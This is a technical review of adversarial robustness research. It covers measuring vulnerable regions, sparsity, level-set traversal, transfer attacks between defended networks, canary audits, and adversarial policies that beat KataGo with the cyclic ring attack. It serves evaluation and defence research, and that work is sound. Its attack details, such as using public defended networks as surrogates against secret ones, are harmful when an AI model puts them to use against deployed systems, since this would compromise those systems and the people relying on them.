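Webb and colleagues first tried multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already checked 500 properties of this network and found that it violated 172 of them for some input. Multi-level splitting found violations of the same 172 properties and none of the other 328, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion points took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations.

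They then tested image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the largest classifier had about two million weights. The two methods agreed at budgets where errors were common enough for plain sampling to find. At smaller budgets there was nothing to compare the estimates with, but the estimates stabilized as the number of random steps increased. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST because its images have about four times as many values.

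Another experiment followed an MNIST network through robust training. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the network had 100 epochs of certified training with a budget that rose from 0.01 to 0.1. Webb and colleagues estimated the size of the vulnerable regions around 50 test images along the way:

- At a budget of 0.1, the regions around most images were negligible even before the certified training began.
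- At 0.2, they shrank during training.
- At 0.3, they began to grow again after about 20 epochs.

Training for a small budget helped at twice that budget but eventually did some harm at three times that budget. Results varied widely between images, and at least one image still had a measurable vulnerable region at 0.1 when training ended. Because this was certified training, it is only indirect evidence about how the regions change under PGD training.

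An image can still have adversarial examples when the estimate is zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss adversarial examples that occupy a smaller fraction of the ball than the threshold, and that the distance to the nearest one may matter more when there is a real attacker. The method would fail on the narrow ramp described earlier, because all samples outside the ramp look equally promising.

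Some methods combine sampling with an attack. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) draws random points from a region of the input space, attacks each one, and counts how many have an adversarial example within a given distance. This measures how much of the region lies close to a decision boundary. The result is in principle a lower bound, since the attack can miss nearby adversarial examples.

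Knowing the size of each vulnerable region would also be useful during training, but computing it exactly takes too long. Zhang and colleagues' method for probabilistic adversarial training would need these sizes to weight the images in each batch correctly. They call the exact weights intractable, and their algorithm omits them. They prove that, with large batches, omitting them amounts to training on data reweighted by how vulnerable each image is.

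### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj measure size with a restricted attack instead of random noise. They confine the attacker to a random part of the ball and enlarge that part until the attack succeeds. If a small part is usually enough, adversarial examples must be plentiful. They call the average size needed the adversarial sparsity, and a higher value means a more robust image.

They consider only perturbations that use the whole budget, as strong attacks nearly always do. The restriction depends on the norm:

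- Under the max norm, a coin toss decides for each of the *n* values in the image whether it moves up or down by ε. The attacker may then choose new directions for *m* randomly selected values. Sparsity is the smallest *m* that allows an error, averaged over many draws.
- Under the Euclidean norm, the program draws a random direction, and the attacker may use any perturbation of length ε within an angle α of it. Sparsity is the smallest such α in radians, again averaged over many draws.

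For each draw, binary search finds the smallest number of values the attacker must control for the attack to succeed. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the program first lets the attacker control 1,536 of them. It then tries 768 if the attack succeeds or 2,304 if the attack fails. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so ten attempts narrow it to about three values.

The attack is PGD with one addition after each step. The program resets every value the attacker does not control to the direction the coin toss gave it. Under the Euclidean norm, it pulls the perturbation back to within the allowed angle. 100 draws, with ten attempts per draw and 20 PGD steps per attempt, require 20,000 steps per image. This takes a few seconds for a small network on a consumer graphics card, because the draws can run in parallel.

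### From sparsity to a number of perturbations

Under the max norm, the perturbations that use the whole budget are the corners of a box, and there are 2ⁿ of them. Suppose that *k* of these corners are adversarial and that they are scattered uniformly at random. An attacker who controls *m* values can reach 2ᵐ corners, which on average include *k* × 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ adversarial ones. This number reaches 1 when

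$$m = n - \log_2 k$$

Olivier and Raj prove that the expected sparsity lies between a quarter of this value and slightly more than this value:

$$\frac{n-\log_2 k}{4}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[S]\ \le\ n-\log_2 k+\frac{e}{e-1}$$

If sparsity followed *n* − log₂ *k* exactly, each additional point would mean half as many adversarial corners.

The assumption of uniform scatter is essential, and Olivier and Raj give an example where it fails. If an image is vulnerable whenever its bottom left pixel gets brighter, half of all corners are adversarial. But for half of the draws, the attacker needs to control that pixel, which on average requires controlling about half the image.

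The linear score also violates the assumption of uniform scatter. An attacker needs to control about 500 of its 3,072 input values, because the coin tosses for the others mostly cancel out. With a sparsity of about 500, uniform scatter would make about one corner in 10¹⁵⁰ adversarial, but the true share is about one in 10¹⁹. The two differ because the adversarial corners of a linear score all resemble one another, so most random restrictions exclude them together.

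For this score, sparsity as a share of all values (500 out of 3,072, or 16%) equals the smallest successful perturbation as a share of the budget. On real networks, sparsity is also easier to justify as a measure of how much control an attacker needs than as a count of perturbations.

### Almost robust images

Olivier and Raj measured sparsity on CIFAR-10 for networks trained in many different ways. The table gives some of their results under the max norm, with a budget of about 8/255.

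| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no defence | 88% | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 81.0% | 47.2% | 277 |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 52.1% | 231 |
| ResNet-18, HAT | 92.1% | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi and colleagues' method | 89.2% | 65.8% | 202 |

PGD training raised sparsity almost fivefold, so it made successful attacks much harder to find even around images it failed to protect. Under the Euclidean norm, with a budget of 0.5, it raised the average angle from 0.18 to 0.55 radians (about 10° to 32°). This is still small compared with the average of nearly 90° that a few isolated adversarial examples would give, since a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The unprotected images therefore have an adversarial example fairly near almost every direction.

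Among the defended networks in the table, average sparsity falls as robust accuracy rises. These results are compatible because sparsity is defined only for images that are still vulnerable. Suppose a network has four vulnerable images with sparsities of 400, 300, 200 and 100, an average of 250. If better training makes the first image robust and leaves the others unchanged, the average drops to 200.

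Olivier and Raj conclude that many gains on robustness benchmarks come from removing the last few adversarial perturbations around images that were already almost robust, while images with large vulnerable regions stay about as vulnerable as before. If this is right, a gain of several points in robust accuracy can reflect a small change in the network.

The averages are also consistent with another explanation. The networks with higher robust accuracy in the table also have higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained one. They therefore correctly classify some images that the PGD-trained network misclassified, but these images are probably still easy to attack, so including them would also lower the average. Following the same images from one network to the next would separate the two effects. Olivier and Raj did not report such a comparison, but they found that a defended network was more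 likely to correctly classify images that had high sparsity on an undefended one. A threshold on sparsity predicted this with 67% precision, which gives their explanation modest support.

The Euclidean results show no clear trend. Sparsity there stayed between 0.51 and 0.59 for all the adversarially trained networks, while robust accuracy ranged from 60% to 82%.

Sparsity is more useful where robust accuracy is zero. Several defences that clean up an image before classification have a robust accuracy of 0% under strong attack. But under the max norm, JPEG compression raised sparsity from 57 to 81 and smoothing raised it to 78, so both offer a little protection. Neither raised it under the Euclidean norm. At large Euclidean budgets, an adversarially trained network had more than five times the sparsity of an ordinary one, although both had a robust accuracy near zero.

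In the same test, the adversarially trained network's sparsity had a small peak at exactly the budget used in training, although sparsity should fall steadily as the budget grows. Olivier and Raj suggest that, for some images, training removes the adversarial examples on the surface of the ball but leaves some inside it. An attacker could then do better by using less than the full budget, which their measure does not allow.

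The measured sparsity also comes out too high whenever the restricted PGD attack misses an adversarial example, because the program then gives the attacker more control than necessary. Exact search on small networks has shown that such misses are common in some cases. Gradient masking would inflate the sparsity too. Multi-level splitting avoids this error because it uses no gradients, but it is much worse at finding very small regions.

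### Large changes that leave the prediction intact

Adversarial training keeps a network's prediction constant near each image, but it can also keep the prediction constant for much more distant images that show something else, a weakness called under-sensitivity. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* describes level-set traversal, a method for exploring this weakness by gradually turning one picture into another while the network remains confident in the original class.

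Take a goose as the source image and a terrier as the target. At each step, the program computes the gradient *g* of the loss for the class "goose" and the difference Δ between the target and the current image. It removes the part of Δ that lies along the gradient and takes a small step in the direction that remains:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{\Delta\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right) - r$$

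The step size η is 0.01. The correction *r* changes each value by at most 0.002 and lowers the loss slightly, which offsets any drop in confidence caused by the surface's curvature. The program stops after 400 steps, or earlier if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below its initial value.

This works because, to a first approximation, confidence changes only along the gradient. For an ImageNet photograph, that leaves 150,527 independent directions in which confidence hardly changes. With neither the correction nor the removal of the gradient component, 400 steps that each cover 1% of the remaining distance would close 98% of the distance to the target. Removing a single direction at each step reduces this progress only slightly.

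On an ordinary ResNet-50, the result looked like the terrier to a person, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The method worked for almost any pair of pictures. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the result, averaging 0.96 over about 1,000 source images with five targets each. The region that the network classifies as a goose therefore has long arms that extend towards pictures of every other class.

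Ordinary adversarial examples have a different geometry. The researchers perturbed images until the network assigned them to a chosen class, then measured its confidence in that class along the straight line from each perturbed image to a real image of the class. Confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between. This is consistent with small vulnerable regions cut off from the rest of their class, although a curved path might still connect them.

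The researchers measured areas as well as single lines. They formed a triangle from the source image and two of the resulting images, then averaged the network's confidence in the source class over 66 points in the triangle. The table compares ordinary networks with those adversarially trained for a perturbation budget of 4/255. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Confidence at the source | Average over the triangle | Average distance from result to target |
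|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.046 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less confident at the source but far more confident across the triangle, so it was more under-sensitive. This comparison may be flawed, because the traversal ended farther from the target on the adversarially trained networks, as shown by the root-mean-square difference per value in the last column. That makes the triangle smaller and may keep its points nearer to the source.

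In a separate test on the ordinary ResNet-50, stopping the traversal after 200 steps left the results 0.052 away from their targets and raised the average confidence to 0.70. Stopping after 300 steps gave a distance of 0.019 and an average confidence of 0.61. At a distance of 0.029, the ordinary network's average confidence would therefore be between 0.61 and 0.70, still well below 0.83, so the difference in distance explains only part of the gap.

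The evidence for DeiT-S is mixed. Adversarial training lowered its average confidence across the triangle, and the resulting images kept visible traces of the source image. On CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks stayed within 0.1 of their source confidence over more than 99% of the triangle, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. This difference is harder to interpret because the images produced with the adversarially trained networks were about five times as far from their targets as those produced with the ordinary network.

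Robust training can cause under-sensitivity even inside the ball. The same paper describes 2020 work by Tramèr and colleagues on an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. They altered digits within that budget so that people would read them differently. The network kept its predictions, as the certificate guaranteed, but at such a large budget this was sometimes a mistake, and its agreement with people fell to 60%.

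### Transfer between defended networks

An attacker who cannot see a target network's weights can craft a perturbation against another network, called a surrogate, and try it on the target. The success rate of such attacks also measures how much the vulnerable regions of the two networks overlap.

*Defense That Attacks* adversarially trained 36 image classifiers on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Testing every pair would have taken too long, so the transfer test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially. The attack had a budget of 16/255 and averaged the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, which helps its perturbations work on other architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images.

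| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary surrogates | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates fairly well but did very badly against attacks from other adversarially trained networks, especially those with similar architectures. Attacks between adversarially trained convolutional networks reduced the targets' accuracy to 9.0%, while attacks from an adversarially trained vision transformer reduced it to 23.8%.

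The suggested cause is that adversarial training teaches different networks to rely on the same parts of a picture. In one ostrich image, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape would then harm every network that relies on it. This explanation is based on inspecting a few example images.

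The perturbation budget is a bigger problem, since it was eight times the one used in training. A direct PGD attack at only 5/255 already lowered the accuracy of these defended targets to between 6% and 13%. The experiment therefore shows that defended networks share weaknesses far outside the range they were trained for, but not how much they share within it.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that large perturbation budgets exaggerate transfer, because a strong enough perturbation damages the image itself, which may make any network fail. At 16/255, PGD perturbations computed on a defended Swin-B transformer fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average. Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary networks on only 6.2%. An attacker can exploit such damage, but the failures it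 causes are weak evidence that the networks share vulnerable regions.

They therefore used a budget of 4/255 and counted only images that every network classified correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rates of PGD attacks transferred between four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with direct attacks on the diagonal.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
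|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

At a budget of 4/255, transferred attacks succeeded on 5.8% of images on average, about 18% as often as direct attacks on the same target. At 16/255, they succeeded on 37.2%, about 43% as often as direct attacks. The budget therefore explains much of the overlap in the earlier study, though some remains at 4/255. Attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the defended ResNet-50 succeeded on only 0.4% of images, so the defended networks share some vulnerabilities that ordinary networks don't.

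Wang and colleagues also compared the networks without relying on attack success. They computed the cosine similarity between two networks' sensitivity maps, which show whether the loss gradient for each value in an image is clearly positive, clearly negative or close to zero. The similarity was consistently positive when both networks were defended and near zero otherwise. The maps of defended networks also concentrated on the main object in the picture, which agrees with the ostrich example.

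The overlap can be much larger between closely related models. Wang and colleagues tested three adversarially trained image encoders in a system that answers questions about pictures. A direct attack at 4/255 succeeded on 13–14% of questions. Attacks transferred between the encoders FARE and SimCLIP succeeded on almost 12%, so nearly every weakness that PGD found in one also existed in the other. Transfers involving TeCoA, the third encoder, succeeded on 6–7%. The three encoders share an architecture and feed the same language model, which probably explains much of the difference from the four classifiers.

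### Attackers without access to the target

The main risk to a company that keeps its defended network secret is that someone else has published a similar one. Wang and colleagues point out that defence methods are usually public even when the deployed weights are not, so an attacker can often download a suitable surrogate. The surrogate should also be adversarially trained, since attacks developed on ordinary networks rarely work on defended ones.

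Keeping the weights secret still helps. In the table above, an attacker with access to the defended ResNet-50 could fool it on 32.2% of images, compared with about 7% for an attacker using one of the other networks. But some attackers can try many images and need only one to succeed. With a success rate of 5.8% and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 images is about 95%. The attacks in these experiments also used a single surrogate and no queries to the target, so an attacker who combines several public networks or queries the target may do better.

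A defender might switch at random between several robust networks, so that the attacker never knows which one will process an image. This makes little difference if the networks are as similar as FARE and SimCLIP, but it should help if they are as different as the four classifiers. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers try to give their defences different weaknesses, as well as making each one robust. They suggest training networks to have dissimilar sensitivity maps, but did not test whether this would make each network less robust.

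## Auditing a defence at its weakest examples

An attacker who can choose which image to attack will choose the easiest one, and robust accuracy does not measure how easy that image is to attack. Two networks can both have a robust accuracy of 50% at a budget of 8/255, even if the images that fail need a perturbation of 7/255 on one network and only 1/255 on the other. To tell the networks apart, a tester has to measure how large a perturbation each image needs, then find the images that need the least to see each defence at its worst.

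### Averages in privacy and certification

Privacy researchers have the same problem. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and evaluations usually report its success over a whole dataset. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a defence that passes such an evaluation while giving one person no privacy at all. It reveals whether that person's record was in the training data and nothing else, so adding other people to the dataset can make the average leakage arbitrarily low. Aerni and colleagues adapted their attack to each of five published defences, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found roughly ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had.

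Averages of certified radii have a similar flaw. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Its certified radius grows with the share of copies that agree. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculate that raising this share from 99% to 99.9% on an easy image adds as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 76% on a hard one. In one of their examples, with two equally common classes and 200 noisy copies per image, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius of 0.913, while one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image has an average radius of 0.909.

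### The margin as a stand-in for distance

The most direct measure of a single image's robustness is the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Exact search can compute this only on small networks, and attacks that estimate it need many steps per image. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the margin, which takes a single run of the network, puts images in the same order. They used the gap between the two highest scores, which equals the margin whenever the prediction is right and can be computed without the correct label.

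A network is margin-consistent if images with larger margins always need larger perturbations to change their predicted class. This condition is provably necessary and sufficient for some margin threshold to separate vulnerable images from robust ones without error at every perturbation budget. If one image has a larger margin than another but needs a smaller perturbation, then at some budget only the first is vulnerable, and any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

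In most adversarially trained networks, the margin ranks images by robustness fairly accurately. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the smallest adversarial perturbation for 10,000 test images on each of 32 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On 30 of them, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the margin and the size of this perturbation was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margin ordered roughly 84% to 93% of image pairs correctly. For a PGD-trained ResNet-18, a margin threshold that flagged 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged 23% of the robust ones. Correlations were similar for ImageNet networks and for CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean attacks.

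The two exceptions had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold wrongly flagged about 83% of their robust images. Both came from methods that train a network to enlarge the distance to its decision boundary. One had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so high robust accuracy does not guarantee an informative margin. Ngnawé and colleagues then trained a small extra network to predict this distance using the classifier's features, which cut the false alarms to 51% and 33%.

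Later work mostly treats the margin as a practical tool. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes it as a common way to choose images for adversarial training. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found that, across 84 trained classifiers, the images whose predictions flip under perturbation mostly have small margins, though it did not focus on adversarial training. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) applies the idea to microscope images of tumours.

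A large margin still doesn't prove that a particular image is robust. Margins can help a tester decide which images to attack first or pass to a verifier, but the threshold described above misses about 5% of the vulnerable images. Ngnawé and colleagues also leave open what happens when an attacker crafts inputs to have large margins.

### Planting mislabelled examples

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weak examples by planting them. They borrow the idea, and the word "canary", from privacy auditing. The audit has four steps:

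1. Train a reference network with the defence under test. For each training image it classifies correctly, find the runner-up, which is the wrong class with the highest score.
2. Select the images with the lowest Taylor scores (defined below), usually 1% of the training set, and replace their labels with the runner-up. The images themselves stay the same.
3. Train a new network on the altered data. Keep only the canaries that it has "learned", meaning that it predicts the planted label for them.
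4. Run 20 PGD steps from each learned canary towards its original label, and count how many return to it.

The Taylor score estimates the lowest margin an attacker could reach within the budget:

$$s(x) = m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the margin, and the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Like FGSM, the formula treats the network as linear around the image.

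The image with the lowest score is not always the one nearest the boundary. At a budget of 8/255, an image with a margin of 2 and a gradient sum of 100 scores about −1.1, while one with a margin of 0.1 and a gradient sum of 20 scores about −0.5. The audit would choose the first image over the second, even though the same linear estimate puts the first about 5/255 from the boundary and the second only about 1/255 away.

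The main result is the recovery rate. If 𝒞 is the set of learned canaries, *y* the original label of each and *f* the network's prediction, the rate is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the perturbed canary gets its original label and 0 if not. PGD again stands in for the exact maximum.

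### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with 500 canaries and a budget of 8/255. The attack success rate is measured on ordinary test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.16% | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 81.73% | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
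| TRADES | 81.16% | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The PGD-trained network learned 337 canaries, and the attack recovered 307 of them. With half the budget, it recovered 61.13%. Two more training runs gave similar recovery rates (88% and 89%), but the rate was 76% with twice as many canaries. Planting the 500 canaries changed robust accuracy by less than two percentage points for each defence, so the usual evaluation would hardly reveal them.

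Jung and Szyller also refined the canaries by moving each learned canary towards its original class by up to 8/255, stopping before the prediction changed, and training again from scratch. For TRADES, two rounds raised the recovery rate from 64.29% to 73.81%. Part of this rise may come from the procedure itself, because the recovery budget is measured from the moved image, which after two rounds can already differ from the original photograph by 16/255.

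Certified radii were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images. Under randomised smoothing, the mean radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. Under CROWN-IBP, a certified training method, it was 0.0459 and 0.0090. No recovery attack succeeded inside a certified radius. For a learned canary, the certificate guarantees that the prediction stays at the planted label, which is wrong. A small radius there is hardly a fault, because it means that the wrong prediction is only weakly robust.

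### Mistakes that a small perturbation corrects

The rates of 36.82% and 91.10% count different events, although Jung and Szyller take the gap between them as evidence of failures that standard evaluation misses. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a recovery does the reverse. A learned canary is also not an uncovered input in this report's sense, because the network misclassifies it before anyone perturbs it.

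Recovery may be the easier of the two, because a canary still looks like its original class, which the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, measured both events without planting canaries, using the same architecture, dataset and budget. When they perturbed test images to help a PGD-trained network, its accuracy rose from 84.08% to 96.92%, correcting about 81% of its mistakes. Hostile perturbations lowered its accuracy to 51.98%, turning about 38% of its correct answers into mistakes.

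| Training | Correct test images turned wrong | Misclassified test images turned right | Canaries turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 38% | 81% | 91% |
| TRADES | 34% | 75% | 64% |

The first two columns come from Tao and colleagues and the last from Jung and Szyller, so small differences mean little. But most of the gap that the audit found under PGD training also appears for ordinary mistakes, and TRADES canaries were harder to turn back than ordinary mistakes. (Such corrections can still do harm. Tao and colleagues worry about someone perturbing test images so that a poor model passes its evaluation.)

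Jung and Szyller's control experiment supports this explanation. They matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar Taylor score. The PGD-trained network predicted the runner-up class for 119 of these 500 images, despite training on their correct labels. The recovery attack succeeded on 118 of the 119 (99.16%) and needed smaller perturbations on average than for the canaries (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). Relabelling therefore gave the auditors more mistakes to test but did not make them easier to reverse. Jung and Szyller accept that such weak examples exist without canaries, and describe relabelling as a way to expose them more reliably.

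The choice of images also made less difference than the method would lead one to expect. Canaries with randomly chosen images and random wrong labels had a recovery rate of 80%, although the network learned only 15 of them.

### How firmly the network learns a wrong label

In another experiment, Jung and Szyller varied how many copies of each canary they put into the training data.

| Copies of each canary | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
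|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 65.88% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 65.60% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 47.60% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 35.88% |

In the first row, "learned" only means that the network predicted the runner-up anyway. Planting one copy did not change the recovery rate, and planting more lowered it. Both rates for a single copy are far below those in the main experiment, and Jung and Szyller do not explain why. The trend in the table still suggests that a high recovery rate partly reflects how weakly the network learned the wrong labels.

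The same effect may explain why TRADES looks best in the audit. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave training images completely random labels. PGD training failed to fit them, while TRADES fitted nearly all of them, even under attack. They attribute this to the part of the TRADES loss that uses unperturbed images, which lets the network memorise the unperturbed images first. In the audit, TRADES learned 98% of the canaries and had the lowest recovery rate, but it also had the lowest robust accuracy of the three defences. Ranking defences by recovery rate could therefore favour a network that memorises labelling errors.

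According to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhu and colleagues make use of the link between wrong labels and attacks by using the number of PGD steps to separate correctly labelled training images from mislabelled ones.

The evidence that mislabelled images are easy to turn back comes from the experiments, and it is harder to prove that they must be. Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove a related result in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. If a classifier fits every label in a large enough dataset with random labelling errors, at least a quarter of all inputs have an adversarial example, because a mislabelled point lies close to so many of them. But they estimate that the theorem could require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples for images the size of MNIST digits. They also construct a case in which a classifier fits a very large noisy dataset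 and remains robust.

### Few learned canaries on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the recovery rates cover only the small share of canaries that each network learned. The PGD-trained network learned 14.65%, MART 3.01% and TRADES 2.41%. The attack recovered 86.95%, 91.71% and 96.44% of these, respectively. The rates exclude all other canaries, including every one where the network resisted the planted label. For TRADES, the attack recovered only about 2.3% of all the canaries planted.

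The perturbation budgets also differ. Jung and Szyller measured robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 but allowed up to 8/255 for recovery, so the two figures assume attackers of different strength as well as measuring different events.

### Comparison with privacy auditing

Canaries, which are records chosen to expose leaks, work well in privacy auditing because they test a formal claim. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can distinguish a model trained with a given record from one trained without it, and the limit holds for every possible record. Auditors can therefore choose the record that leaks most, train models with and without it, and disprove the claim if an attack distinguishes them better than the limit allows. A mislabelled record can serve as a canary because memorising it is itself the kind of leak auditors are looking for.

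Robust accuracy does not guarantee robustness on every example, and it does not cover images with altered labels. Jung and Szyller acknowledge that a single adversarial example cannot refute such a score. Certified defences do provide guarantees for individual images, but the audit found no violations of these guarantees.

The audit is more informative about memorisation. The three defences differ by three points in robust accuracy but by 31 points in the share of wrong labels they learned. The standard scores do not include this share, which someone training on data with labelling errors would want to know.

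### A control with the original labels

A tester could check whether the Taylor score picks out a defence's weakest examples without changing any labels. The tester would attack the high-risk images that the network classifies correctly and compare the success rate with that for random images of the same classes. Both groups should come from the test set, since networks are much more robust on images they trained on. Jung and Szyller's matched images come close to this control, but the published results cover only the 119 that the network already assigned to the runner-up.

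A second control would isolate the effect of relabelling by training several networks with the canaries and several with the same images correctly labelled, then running the same attacks on nearby test images that both groups classify correctly. If the attacks succeeded more often on the networks trained with canaries, the planted labels would have weakened the defence near those canaries. The first control needs no extra training once the defended network exists. Jung and Szyller scored all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in only 26 seconds.

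## Blind spots in adversarially trained Go programs and language models

An attack on an image classifier typically searches a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance of one image. Attacks on Go programs and chatbots have no such limit, because a Go player can make any legal move and a user can type any text. Developers can still use adversarial training by finding failures and training the model on them, but nobody can run a complete verifier over the roughly 10¹⁷² possible states of a Go game.

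### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when researchers began these attacks, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search follows promising moves and replies from the current position until it reaches a position it has not examined, which the network then evaluates. Each pass is called a visit. After a set number of visits, the program uses the accumulated estimates to pick its move. More visits make it stronger but slower. KataGo's December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits per move to be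 superhuman.

The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. Since every game is against an equally strong opponent, one might expect this training to remove any easily exploited weakness.

### Training an adversary against a frozen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, whose weights no longer change. The adversary learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reaches the opponent's turn, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, but doesn't need access to its weights or gradients.

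A new adversary loses almost every game, so it has little to learn from. Training therefore starts against early versions of KataGo with little or no search and moves to stronger ones whenever the adversary wins often enough.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which a simple rule prevented. The researchers then attacked the corrected program and in 2022 found the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and the adversary then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

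Human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

### Robustness without a perturbation ball

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Since they had no perturbation budget, they proposed three other ways to define robustness:

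- A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid in the same position.
- Its training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games.
- Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly additional search improves its results against an adversary.

Training-compute robustness plays a role similar to the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Experiments can only give an upper bound on it, because a better attack might need less compute. Repeating KataGo's own training should produce an equally strong opponent that wins half the games. A 50% win rate therefore never requires more than 100% of KataGo's training compute, and an adversary that reaches it with only 5% has found a weakness.

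The table lists the adversaries' win rates by the number of visits the defended program used. The compute column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Adversary | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original ring | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Known positions, May 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 47% | – |
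| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine training rounds | Ring from ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine training rounds | New ring A | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine training rounds | New ring B | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Transformer network | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

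### Training on positions from known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version.

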